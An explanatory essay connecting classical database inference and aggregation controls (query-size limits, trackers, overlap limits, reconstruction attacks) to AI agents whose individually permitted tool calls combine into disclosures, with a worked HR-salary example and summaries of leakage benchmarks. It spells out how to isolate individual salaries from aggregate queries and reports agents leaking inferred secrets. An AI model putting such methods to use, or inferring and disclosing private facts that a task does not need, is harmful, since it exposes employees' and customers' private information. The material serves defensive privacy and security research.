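# The inference and aggregation problem from database security, applied to the actions of AI agents

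## What the inference and aggregation problems are, and how agents raise them

In database security, the inference problem arises when someone deduces protected information from information they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it. Census agencies have long controlled inference in the tables they publish, and computer scientists took up the question for online databases after a 1970 study by L. J. Hoffman and W. F. Miller, as Denning and Schlorer recount in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983).

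AI agents raise both problems again. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database, a calendar or an email account, and reading what they return. Its operator usually checks each call against permissions, but a long series of permitted calls can give the agent, or someone who reads its output, knowledge that no permission covers.

Suppose a company of twenty employees runs a human-resources (HR) assistant of this sort. The assistant may ask the payroll system for the total salary of any group of 4 to 16 people and report that total, but it may not report what any one person earns. It can also read the staff's calendars and project lists, which show who works on which project, and it can send email. Managers ask it ordinary questions, such as what the design team costs or who is free on Thursday. None of these permissions looks dangerous alone. The total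 for six people doesn't reveal anyone's salary, and calendar entries and project lists don't include pay.

### Statistical and multilevel databases

The payroll system in this example is a statistical database, which releases sums and averages about groups while protecting the individuals in them. Denning and Schlorer describe a hospital whose doctors read patients' records directly while its administrators see only summaries. Protection is hard because every statistic contains some trace of the records behind it. An inquirer, meaning whoever collects the answers, can correlate enough harmless statistics to recover a single value.

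The limits of 4 and 16 are an example of what Denning and Schlorer call query-set-size control. In a database of N records, the system refuses any total that covers fewer than k records or more than N − k. Here N is 20 and k is 4. The upper limit is needed because the people left out of a very large group form a very small one, and anyone who knows the company's whole payroll can find the small group's total by subtraction. Denning and Schlorer judged the rule trivial to implement but easy to subvert when used alone.

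Military and government systems, by contrast, needed multilevel databases, which hold items at ordered security levels such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Each user has a clearance, which sets the highest level he may read, and the system returns only data within it. The inference problem here is that a user can infer a fact above his clearance from data within it. Sushil Jajodia gives an example in a survey in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, a workshop volume edited by Burns (1993). A plane's destination is secret, but the amount of fuel that each destination requires is unclassified, and the ground crew has to know how much to load. The crew therefore learns something about where the plane is going. Jajodia thought the leak tolerable where many destinations need the same amount of fuel, since the alternative was to clear everyone who fuels planes to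 the secret level.

Jajodia also distinguished inference from the covert channel, in which someone with access to high-level data signals it to an accomplice at a lower level. Because inference needs no accomplice, he pointed out, even a database that met the highest grade of the US Defense Department's security criteria would not stop it. Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, makes the same point about access control in general, which blocks the direct route to a protected item but leaves the indirect routes open. Chen defines an inference channel as the smallest set of data sufficient to deduce the protected item.

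### Inference and aggregation defined

Researchers used both terms loosely, and the US National Computer Security Center tried to sort them out in its Technical Report 005, *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems* (1996), by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues. They define the inference problem as that of users deducing higher-level information from lower-level data that they can see. They also reproduce a version in set notation by Dorothy Denning. For a given user, divide the database into VISIBLE, the items he may access, and INVISIBLE, the items he may not. Let KNOWN be the set of items he knows, whether from earlier answers or from some outside source. There is an inference problem when

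KNOWN ∩ INVISIBLE ≠ ∅

In the HR example, the twenty salaries belong to INVISIBLE, and the protection fails once any of them enters KNOWN. An ordinary access check tests only whether a request touches INVISIBLE and keeps no estimate of KNOWN.

Ashby and colleagues distinguish inference from direct disclosure, in which the system gives a protected value to someone who should not have it. With inference, the person has to work out the value and often isn't certain of it.

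In their definition, an aggregation problem exists only when somebody has explicitly classified a collection of items at a higher level than the individual items. They divide these problems into two kinds. One is data association, in which the link between different kinds of item is sensitive. A list of employees' names and a list of the salaries their employer pays may each be unclassified, while the fact that a particular person earns a particular salary is sensitive. Likewise, the names of companies and government agencies are unclassified, but the fact that a certain company works for a certain agency may be secret. Database designers have a good remedy, which is to store the link in its own table and classify that table.

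In cardinal aggregation, a collection of many items of the same kind is sensitive because of how many it contains. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues ask what classifying the book is meant to protect. It could be the size of the agency, the staffing of each department or the identity of a few special employees, and without an answer nobody can say how many entries are too many. The purpose is clearer in their example of circuit outages. Knowing that one or two circuits in a network are down is of little use to an attacker, but a list of all the outages may show him that the network temporarily depends on a single point, which he can then attack.

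Some data owners classify a set of records by how many it contains. At the 1991 workshop behind Burns's volume, Victoria Ashby reported Army rules under which a set of more than five records was secret and a smaller set unclassified. A program can enforce such a rule, but some attendees objected that what needed protection was whatever a reader could infer from the records, and that counting them was a poor substitute. The objection has force, and it fits how Ashby and colleagues relate the two problems. They treat inference as a vulnerability and aggregation as a type of classification rule, which owners often adopt to reduce that vulnerability while leaving the single items open for daily use. They add that some researchers consider cardinal rules, like the Army's, fundamentally unsound, and that in 1996 nobody had an effective mechanism for enforcing them.

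The HR assistant faces both kinds. The link between a name and a salary is a data association. The calendars are an example of cardinal aggregation. One entry in which two directors meet an employment lawyer is routine, but three months of everyone's entries may show that the company is about to close a department.

Inferences also vary in how tightly the conclusion follows. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel, in the volume that Burns edited, sorted inference channels into three types on this basis:

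- A deductive channel exists when a formal proof leads from the visible data to the protected item. Arithmetic on payroll totals that fixes one salary exactly would be such a proof.
- An abductive channel exists when the proof goes through only with an added assumption. If an employee has vanished from every project list but still has a calendar, an inquirer might assume that he is on long leave. Garvey and his co-authors proposed to put a cost on each assumption and each step of the proof, so that a low total cost would mark a dangerous channel.
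- A probabilistic channel exists when the visible data make the protected fact more likely than some limit that the owner accepts. A private appointment every second Tuesday afternoon may do this for an illness.

Language models readily find plausible explanations for scattered evidence, so abductive and probabilistic inference probably matter more with agents than with users who typed queries by hand.

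Two assumptions bound much of the classical work. One is the closed-world assumption, which Denning and many others adopted: both the information that feeds an inference and the information inferred must be in the database. This makes the search for channels manageable. Ashby and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic, since a real adversary also uses specialist knowledge and common sense, and they conclude that for this reason no general solution to the inference problem is possible. (A language model carries a good deal of common knowledge into every task, so with agents the assumption fails from the start.)

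The other assumption is that only confidentiality is at stake. In the 1996 analysis, integrity (data stay correct) and availability (people can get the data they need) come up mainly because measures against inference can harm them. If a company classifies too much, its staff can't do their jobs. Ashby and colleagues note that putting every item at the high level and clearing every user to read it would end all unauthorised inference, but the levels would then no longer protect anything.

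### From database users to agents

An agent works in a loop. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The host software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines tool calls broadly enough to cover both reading and writing, so looking something up counts as a tool call, as does making a payment. The agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of calls and results in one run.

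The usual safeguard is a per-action guard, which allows or blocks each call without regard to the others. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its weakness formally. A trajectory a₁a₂…aₙ is locally authorised if every action aᵢ passes its check in the state where the agent takes it. The global policy Φ expresses what the user authorised for the run as a whole. The weakness is that a locally authorised trajectory, or a pair of them, can violate Φ.

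This describes deployed systems fairly well. Surapani and colleagues studied the permission systems for agents on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. These systems restrict which tools or services an agent can reach, but they do not check whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read and written. If an agent is allowed to read files and send email, they do not stop it from reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that query and analyse databases, reports the same gap. The guards check one call at a time and never track cumulative disclosure across the session.

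The vocabulary of database security carries over almost term by term.

| In a database | With an agent | In the HR example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Tool call | A request for the total salary of six named people |
| Answer | Tool result | The sum that the payroll system returns |
| History of queries | Trajectory | That request, some calendar look-ups and an email |
| Check on a single query | Per-action guard | The rule that a group must have 4 to 16 members |
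| User | Inquirer | The assistant, the manager who reads its reply, or whoever receives its email |

The last row is awkward because in a classical database the user who asks is also the user who learns the answer, whereas an agent asks on somebody's behalf and may have access to more than that person does. The database may also be unable to identify that person. *Data Agents Under Attack* notes that many deployments connect the agent through one shared account, which can read far more than most users are allowed to.

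Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, puts the resulting question in a formula. An agent makes authorised accesses to resources d₁, …, dⱼ and combines them with a function f:

f(d₁, …, dⱼ) → r

The question is whether the person who made the request is authorised to have r. Tallam traces this question to statistical databases and to the handling of classified documents, where officials call the problem the mosaic effect, and names three things that agents change. The function f is a neural network, whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The set of resources may not be known in advance, because the agent finds some of them as it works. The person who receives r may not know what went into it. Tallam adds that the question does not depend on prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that an agent will read, and would still arise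 in a system whose agents never followed such instructions.

Researchers disagree about how far the old research helps. Surapani and colleagues argue that the analogy is sound in principle, because individually authorised accesses can combine into unauthorised knowledge, but that the mechanisms do not transfer directly. Database inference assumes a fixed dataset and statistical queries, while an agent combines changing outputs from many tools by reasoning in natural language. That seems right for the HR assistant's calendars and email, but it is too sweeping for the payroll tool, which remains a statistical database whatever program queries it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, argues more broadly that aggregation has grown from a problem within one data store to one that spans a whole execution.

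### What the agent learns, what others learn, and what the agent does

An agent that learns too much most closely resembles the curious database user. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies this problem where the user's instruction is benign, the tools work properly and nobody acts in bad faith. Each test case must involve a sensitive conclusion that can be inferred from the tool results together but not from any single one, and that the task does not require. When asked to find a date for a team lunch, the HR assistant might read enough calendars and project lists to work out that the company is easing one employee out.

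It is debatable whether this does any harm while the assistant keeps the conclusion to itself, because no person has learned the secret yet, unlike when a human user infers it. But the conclusion can still leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* lists logging systems, compromised tools and other agents among the places where an adversary can read sensitive data that never appear in the final answer.

An outsider can also learn too much from what the agent outputs, even if the agent was entitled to everything it read. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) deals with protected values that are legitimately in the agent's context and then leak through the arguments of a tool call. For example, permission to use an email tool allows the agent to send a message but doesn't determine which values the message may contain or who may receive it. A filter that checks only the agent's final reply to the user can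 miss the leak.

In the terms of the 1996 report, a salary copied into an email is direct disclosure, and a guard that inspected each message could in principle catch it. Inference by an outsider is harder to stop. Over several weeks, the assistant might send a recruiter salary totals for a few groups in some messages and the members of those groups in others. The recruiter could then work out an individual salary, even though no message contained one.

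Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden effect even when no secret is involved. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) sketches two examples. In the first, an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G mobile network gradually moves it away from the slice that serves public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, but the network misses the prescribed recovery window. In the second, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each is justified, but together they violate the care pathway's aggregate observation window. The HR assistant could do something similar by separately emailing each member of a project team permission to take Friday off. Every message would be within its permissions, but nobody would be working on the project that day.

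This last type of failure lies outside the classical problem. Nobody has deduced anything, and the harm is to integrity and availability, which Ashby and colleagues left out of the problem's definition. A control that measures how much an inquirer has learned would therefore not detect it. Controls that consult a record of past actions may still help, because they can be used for more than limiting the accumulation of secrets. For example, the Chinese Wall policy bars a market analyst who has inside knowledge of one company from advising its competitors. The policy restricts what the analyst may do next based on what he has already seen, but Ashby and colleagues say it is not an aggregation problem, because it does not treat the combined information as more sensitive than its parts.

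## How permitted queries are combined to isolate a protected value

Suppose a manager asks the HR assistant for the combined salary of ten named employees, and the answer is 640,000. He then asks for the combined salary of the same ten plus Dana, and the answer is 712,000. Both groups are within the payroll tool's size limits of 4 and 16, so both requests are allowed. The difference, 72,000, is Dana's salary. A tool could refuse the second request, but only if it kept a record of the first.

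Most attacks on statistical databases elaborate on this subtraction. Denning and Schlorer give the example of an engineering department with one female professor, whose salary is the total of all the professors' salaries minus the total of the men's. Sometimes the inquirer already knows one of the two figures. In *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019) imagine an agency reporting that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35. Either resident can double the average and subtract his own age to learn his neighbour's.

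### Trackers

Size limits stop an inquirer from asking about one person directly, but he can ask about a larger group that includes that person and subtract the total for everyone else in it. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives the example of a college with twelve employees where the smallest permitted group is two. An inquirer knows that Dodd is the only female computer-science professor. The system refuses to total salaries for a group of one, so he asks for the total pay of all women, which is $90,000, and of all women except computer-science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The group he subtracts is called an individual tracker, a method Jan Schlorer devised. It works only for Dodd, so the inquirer needs a different tracker for each new target.

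Denning and colleagues showed that a single group can serve for everyone. As before, N is the number of records and k the size of the smallest permitted group. A general tracker is any group T with at least 2k and at most N − 2k members. Write T′ for everyone outside T, q(X) for the total over a group X, and C ∪ T for everyone who is in C or T or both. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

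q(C) = q(C ∪ T) + q(C ∪ T′) − [q(T) + q(T′)]

The first two totals count each member of C twice and everyone else once. The bracket counts everyone once, so subtracting it leaves each member of C counted once.

In the HR example, N is 20 and k is 4, so any group of 8 to 12 people is a general tracker. The ten employees in the manager's first request are one such group. Suppose the legal team consists of Dana and Omar, and Omar is one of those ten. The manager wants the team's total, but the tool refuses to give it because the team has only two people.

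| Group | Members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| T (the ten, with Omar) | 10 | 640,000 |
| T′ (the other ten, with Dana) | 10 | 590,000 |
| Legal team ∪ T | 11 | 712,000 |
| Legal team ∪ T′ | 11 | 648,000 |

The last two totals add up to 1,360,000 and the first two to 1,230,000, so the legal team earns 130,000. When the target is Dana alone, the formula reduces to the subtraction at the start of this section. Once the manager has the totals for T and T′, he needs one more query for each salary, so he can get the whole payroll with 22 queries.

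The size condition guarantees that the tool will answer every query in the formula. T and T′ are each large enough already, and neither has more than N − 2k members, so adding C, which has fewer than k, gives a group of fewer than N − k. A group can satisfy the condition only if k is at most a quarter of N.

Almost every database has such a group. In many statistical databases, an inquirer can't name people and has to describe them by characteristics such as sex or department. Records that share every characteristic then form a class that no query can split. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever N is at least 4k and there are at least 2k + 1 classes. The proof uses the fact that if at least 2k + 1 positive whole numbers add up to 4k, some of them add up to exactly 2k. Some combination of classes therefore always has a suitable size. When k is 4, nine classes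 of employee are enough. The HR tool accepts names, so it can distinguish all twenty employees.

They also estimated that a database with as few as nine records has less than a 1% chance of having no general tracker, assuming that each record is equally likely to fall into any class. An inquirer could usually find a tracker by guessing, because Schlorer had calculated that often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers if all the values of each characteristic are equally common. A varied population makes a database more useful to statisticians, and it also makes a tracker more likely.

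The company could raise k. At k = 6, the tool answers only for groups of 6 to 14, and no general tracker exists. But Denning and colleagues describe a double tracker, which works for k up to a third of N and uses a group T inside a larger group U. One subtraction recovers the part of C outside T and another recovers the part inside T, so a small target takes four totals. The double tracker also fails at k = 7, but the tool still permits the manager's original groups of ten and eleven up to k = 9.

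At k = 10 the tool answers only for groups of exactly ten, but the manager can still work out Dana's figure. He takes Dana and the original ten colleagues and asks for the total of each of the eleven possible groups of ten. Each person appears in ten of those groups, so the answers add up to ten times the total for all eleven people. He divides by ten to get 712,000, then subtracts the total for the group without Dana, which leaves her figure. This limit would also make the tool nearly useless to a manager who wants to know what a team of six costs. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe size limits ruin a database for statistics without securing its records.

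### Limits on overlap

The manager's two groups share ten members, and the subtraction works because those ten cancel. An obvious countermeasure is to limit how many people two queries may have in common. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much this helps. They considered totals over groups of exactly k people, so k is now the size of every group and not just a minimum. No two groups may share more than r members, and the inquirer already knows l of the values. The smallest number of queries S that can reveal a further value satisfies

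S ≥ 1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

To isolate one salary, the inquirer has to cancel every other unknown salary in his queries, and a salary can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query covers k people. He can leave at most l + 1 of them uncancelled, namely the target and the l people whose salaries he already knows. Each later query can repeat at most r people from the first, so he needs at least (k − (l + 1)) / r more queries.

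If each query covers a group of ten, any two groups share at most two members, and the inquirer knows no salaries in advance, the lower bound is 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so isolating one salary takes at least six queries. If the inquirer already knows three salaries, the bound falls to 1 + 6/2 = 4. When groups may share all but one member, two queries are enough for an inquirer who knows a single salary. For example, a manager restricted to groups of exactly ten can ask for the total salary of himself and nine colleagues, then for the total of Dana and the same nine. He can subtract the first total from the second and add his own salary to get Dana's.

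Dobkin and colleagues also constructed attacks that come fairly close to the bound. For groups of four that share at most one member, the bound is four queries, and their construction uses seven. The manager arranges twelve of Dana's colleagues in a grid of three rows and four columns. He asks for the total of each row, and then for the total of each column together with Dana. Every group has four members, and no two groups share more than one. If the three row totals add up to 750,000 and the four column totals, including Dana, add up to 1,038,000, the difference is 288,000. The column totals cover the same twelve people plus Dana four times, so this difference is four times her salary, which is again 72,000.

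A strict overlap limit can protect values when the database is small. For groups of four with an overlap of at most one, Dobkin and colleagues' results imply that no series of queries can isolate a value in a database of fewer than ten records if the inquirer knows none of them beforehand. A company of twenty is also safe with groups of ten and an overlap of at most three, but only because the tool could answer just two such questions before it had to refuse all others. Three groups of ten that share at most three members pairwise would need at least 21 people.

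Denning and Schlorer point out that most statistical studies need a total for everybody and separate totals for men and women, which a strict limit on overlap between queries forbids. They dismissed the control as of no practical interest because it withholds so much information. Dobkin and colleagues were more hopeful because their bound shows that limiting both the overlap and the number of queries can protect a database. The bound applies to one inquirer whose prior knowledge the owner can estimate. If two managers pool their answers, limits applied to each of them separately no longer protect the database.

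Dobkin and colleagues showed that medians can reveal individual values, as sums can, even when the answer doesn't indicate whose value it is. If all the values are different, at most eleven medians over groups of five are enough to determine someone's value exactly, although the inquirer can't choose whose.

### Noisy answers

Every attack described so far relies on exact answers. When the answers are totals, each one is a linear equation in the unknown salaries. A value is exposed once the equations leave only one possibility for it. Dobkin and colleagues give an example with nine political donors and twelve totals of their contributions, grouped by industry, party, region and treatment by the government. Each total covers three donors, but together the totals determine every contribution. Small errors in the answers would not necessarily prevent this, even though the equations would no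 longer hold exactly.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors in the answers are not enough to protect individual values. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database in which each of N people has one secret yes-or-no value. The inquirer knows everything else about them and asks how many people in a given group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to αN, where α is a fraction such as 0.05.

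In the exhaustive version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group of the N people, which takes 2^N queries. He then picks any list of yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within the permitted error, αN. Such a list always exists, because the true one qualifies. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such list is wrong about at most 4αN people. If the permitted error is 5% of N, he recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

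Suppose that the payroll tool drops its size limits and instead reports how many people in a group earn more than 60,000, with an error of at most one person, or 5% of the twenty employees. An inquirer asks about every possible group, which takes about a million queries. Any list of high and low earners that is consistent with all the answers must be right about at least 16 employees. If a list is wrong about five, at least three of the errors go in the same direction, say three high earners marked as low earners. One of the queries covered exactly those three people. Their true count is three, and the list implies zero. The true count is within one of the reported answer, and a consistent list's count must be too, so the two can differ by at most two. The answer to that query therefore rules out the list. The inquirer doesn't need to know which query this is, because he has asked them all.

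A program can feasibly make a million queries, but the number needed doubles with every additional record. Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack uses randomly chosen groups, and the number of queries it needs grows only in proportion to N. The inquirer lets each secret take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find values consistent with all the answers, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1. The attack works because two lists that differ in many places will almost certainly give noticeably different counts on at least one of the random groups. With high probability, it recovers all but a constant multiple of (αN)² of the secrets.

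This attack requires more accurate answers, with an error well below √N, which is about the error that random sampling would produce. In a database of 10,000 people, √N is 100. If the answers are accurate to within 10 people, the attack recovers the correct value for all but roughly 100 people, again up to a constant factor.

Cohen and colleagues describe several extensions that make the result harder to dismiss:

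- The secrets can be numbers such as salaries. The inquirer then recovers most of them approximately.
- Not every answer has to be accurate. The efficient attack works if at least 75% of the answers have small errors, and the exhaustive one if 51% do.
- The queries need not name anyone. Counts of people with a given combination of ordinary characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can be enough.

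Some kinds of query, such as histograms, allow strong protection with much less noise. Larger errors don't by themselves make a database private. A system that discarded half its records at random and answered from the rest would defeat the exhaustive attack, since half of the secrets would be gone, but it might expose everyone in the remaining half. The result does establish a minimum level of noise. A system that answers many varied questions must add noise in proportion to how much it answers, and later work on calibrated noise started from this requirement.

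These attacks have also worked on real systems. Diffix is a commercial system that answers statistical queries while trying to protect the underlying records, and its makers ran bounty programmes for breaking it. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes two successful attacks, one by Aloni Cohen and Nissim in 2017–18 and another by Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman in 2020. The makers have since addressed the weaknesses these attacks exposed. Cohen and colleagues report that a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt a stricter form of noise for the 2020 census.

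### The state of the controls in 1989

Well before Dinur and Nissim's proof, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) compared the controls that researchers had proposed. The criteria included security, the amount of useful information a control let through, its cost, and how well it held up against an inquirer with outside knowledge. Adam and Wortmann distinguished exact disclosure, in which the inquirer learns a value, from partial disclosure, in which he rules a value out or gets a good estimate. Learning that Dana earns at least 70,000 would be partial disclosure.

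Adam and Wortmann found a consensus that size limits were simple to get around with little effort. They rated overlap limits only slightly higher, because for typical settings Dobkin and colleagues' bound is too low to hinder anyone. Overlap limits also take a lot of computation, since the system must compare each new query with all the user's earlier ones.

Three other ways of restricting queries did prevent exact disclosure: auditing past queries, suppressing selected cells in published tables, and partitioning. With partitioning, the company in the HR example would divide its staff into five fixed blocks of four, and the tool would answer only for whole blocks or combinations of them. Subtracting one answer from another could then reveal a block's total but not one person's salary. However, a manager couldn't get a total for a project team drawn from several blocks. Staff changes could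 also reveal a salary. If Dana joins a block in April and nobody else's pay changes, the block's totals for March and April differ by her salary. Designers of partitioned databases proposed delaying such updates or adding dummy records, but dummy records can distort the statistics.

None of the three prevented partial disclosure, and Adam and Wortmann concluded that no single method prevented both exact and partial disclosure. No method combined strong security with rich information and low cost either. They recommended combining methods, and for databases that change continuously and answer questions online they preferred perturbation, which adds noise to the data or the answers.

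Following the statistician Tore Dalenius, they also argued that the only way to eliminate disclosure altogether might be to eliminate statistics. They recommended that a system instead prevent exact disclosure and make accurate estimates difficult, so that an inquirer would need a large number of independent answers, set by the owner, to narrow down a protected value. Dinur and Nissim's result supports giving up on eliminating disclosure, but it also shows that accurate estimates can take less work than they appear to, because an inquirer who can solve for everyone's values at once doesn't have to average many answers about one person.

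### From totals to tool results

The subtraction gives 72,000 whether a clerk, a script or a language model sends the two queries, so the classical attacks apply unchanged to an agent that queries a database. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that translate questions in plain language into database queries. It lists nine patterns in which a series of queries leaks protected data, including complement queries and inference from aggregates, both known since the 1970s.

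With an agent, the attack takes less effort and need not be intentional. The manager with the grid had to plan seven queries and do the arithmetic. If he asked an agent to estimate Dana's pay, it could do both in one run, and every query would pass the size check. An agent might also disclose her salary by accident. If a manager asks how much the design team's cost rose when Dana joined, a helpful agent would subtract one permitted total from another, and the difference would be her salary.

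The theory is much less useful for the assistant's other tools. The bounds above assume a fixed list of unknown values and queries whose relation to those values is known exactly. Most tool results are text, such as a calendar entry or an email, and provide no equations to solve. *Data Agents Under Attack* makes a similar distinction, arguing that agents which only read unstructured text do not expose the same query-driven channel as agents which query databases. They do lack that channel, but an agent can still infer protected information from text. A single calendar entry titled "Dana: redundancy terms" would reveal more than a thousand routine ones, and no formula based on the number of entries, or on how many people they have in common, can express the difference. The owner of a payroll table can sometimes prove that no series of permitted queries isolates a salary, but nobody has a comparable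 way to calculate how many entries in a shared calendar are safe to read.

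## What experiments show about agents that combine permitted information

Nobody can calculate how much text is safe for an agent to read, so researchers have measured what agents leak. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 report leak rates from below 1% to above 90%, and much of the variation comes from what they count as a leak. Some count oversharing, which is closer to direct disclosure, because the agent passes on a whole sensitive item that it read in one place. Others count combination, the inference problem proper, in which a secret emerges only when someone puts several harmless items together.

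The studies use constructed scenarios, and most rely on a language model to judge whether a secret leaked. They are therefore better for comparing agents and defences than for estimating how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

### Combining the results of several tools

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* tests the combination of permitted information most directly. In its main example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant's tools return a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant infers that the employee may be looking for a new job and mentions this in the report, which goes to his manager.

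The benchmark has 1,000 cases like this one. To build each case, its designers split a secret into two to five fragments, placed each fragment in a different tool result alongside something the task needed, and wrote a harmless request that required all of those results. The model is given descriptions of six tools, chooses some, receives their stored results and writes an answer. A case counts as a leak if the answer states or clearly implies the secret. Language models checked that the secret could be inferred from the fragments together but not from any single result. Human reviewers went through 30% of the cases and agreed with those checks 94% of the time.

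Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the secret in 88.6%. Leak rates varied little between models, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest at 86.4%. When four of the models could reason before answering, their leak rate fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. But the written reasoning contained the secret in 82.4% of cases, and in 11.0% the secret appeared only in the reasoning.

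Leakage also rose with the number of fragments, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five. The agent has to read every fragment to do its task, so additional fragments probably give it more evidence rather than a harder puzzle. The increase doesn't show whether leaks build up over a long run.

These rates are high partly by design. The agent can't avoid reading the evidence, so its only safeguard is to withhold the conclusion. Still, every task had a safe answer. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same tools and got the same results. GPT-5.4 reported that two background-check records matched. Qwen3-32B reported the match too, but added that a marker in the records referred to custody and a court outcome.

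Telling the models to reveal only what the task required, or to follow privacy law, helped little. Without reasoning, leakage stayed above 86% under all three instructions the researchers tried, and the lowest rate with reasoning was 69.8%. Training Qwen3-32B on examples of discreet answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, worked somewhat better. On a separate set of 500 cases, this cut its leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, while task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%.

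### Fragments held by different agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave the fragments to different agents and had an attacker collect them. In their example, one agent knows which customer number belongs to which name, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. The attacker joins the three tables on the customer number they share and learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. This data association suggests that he may be worried about his heart.

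The attacker was an agent running Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask and whom. The experiment therefore measures how well the other agents resist, not whether the attacker could have found the plan alone. The 119 scenarios included harmless combinations as well as sensitive ones, because refusing every request would keep the information secure but make an agent useless.

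The researchers tested two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what he could do with the answer. In the consensus defence, the agents share their histories of questions and answers, but not their private tables, and vote on each new question, which is refused if any agent votes to block it. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios blocked, then the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

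| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning, with a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B let through 68.9% of the sensitive scenarios and the same share of the harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two rates also matched. GPT-5 did distinguish sensitive scenarios from harmless ones, and it was the only model that gained much from seeing a list of sensitive combinations together with the earlier queries. A record of past requests evidently helps only if the model can work out what those requests reveal together.

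Theory of mind blocked more than consensus did in all three models, but it also blocked more harmless work. It isn't clear that the shared history explains consensus's better balance. Patil and colleagues also had a single agent vote several times on its own, again with any one vote enough to block. For Qwen3-32B, the average of the two percentages was 78.7 with this method and 78.4 with consensus. Some of the benefit probably comes from letting any one of several votes block.

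A stricter measure is the share of paired scenarios in which a defence both blocked the sensitive inference and allowed the harmless counterpart. No defence was close to reliable on this measure. The best result was 61.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with consensus.

### What web searches reveal

A research agent can leak private information through its web searches, because they pass through outside services. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 chains of questions, most of which draw on both a company's private documents and the public web. The answer to one question becomes part of a later one, so the agent often needs a private fact to write its next search. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at the retailer Lee's Market. Its next search, for another question, includes the figure 15%. An observer who sees all three searches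 can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

The observer is a language model that sees only the web queries, in order, and not the documents, reasoning or final answer. Gurung and colleagues tested whether it could guess what the agent was researching, answer specific questions about the company's private facts, or state such facts without being given a question. Their main leak rate is the share of runs in which the observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right.

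They began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that solved 48.7% of the chains and leaked in 34.0% of its runs. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. When they rewarded only good research, it solved 59.3% of the chains but leaked in 51.8% of runs. The trained agent made 7.4 web queries per chain, up from 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from.

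The researchers next added a penalty for leaking. A classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries exposes a private fact. Let w be the agent's newest batch of queries, and W the recent batches including w. The penalty is the larger of two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The direct cost applies when the new batch is revealing on its own, and the mosaic cost applies when the batch makes the earlier queries more revealing. Suppose the earlier queries together score 0.55, the new batch alone scores 0.2, and all the queries together score 0.9. The direct cost is zero because 0.2 is below the threshold, but the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. A per-action guard would compute only the direct cost, so it would let the batch through.

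Trained with this penalty, the agent solved 58.1% of the chains and leaked in 6.5% of runs. It made 5.1 web queries per chain, more than the untrained agent, so the improvement came from how it worded them. Only 16.8% of its queries named the company, down from 42.9% before training, and 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%. A cap on the number of searches would have favoured the untrained agent, even though it leaked five times as often.

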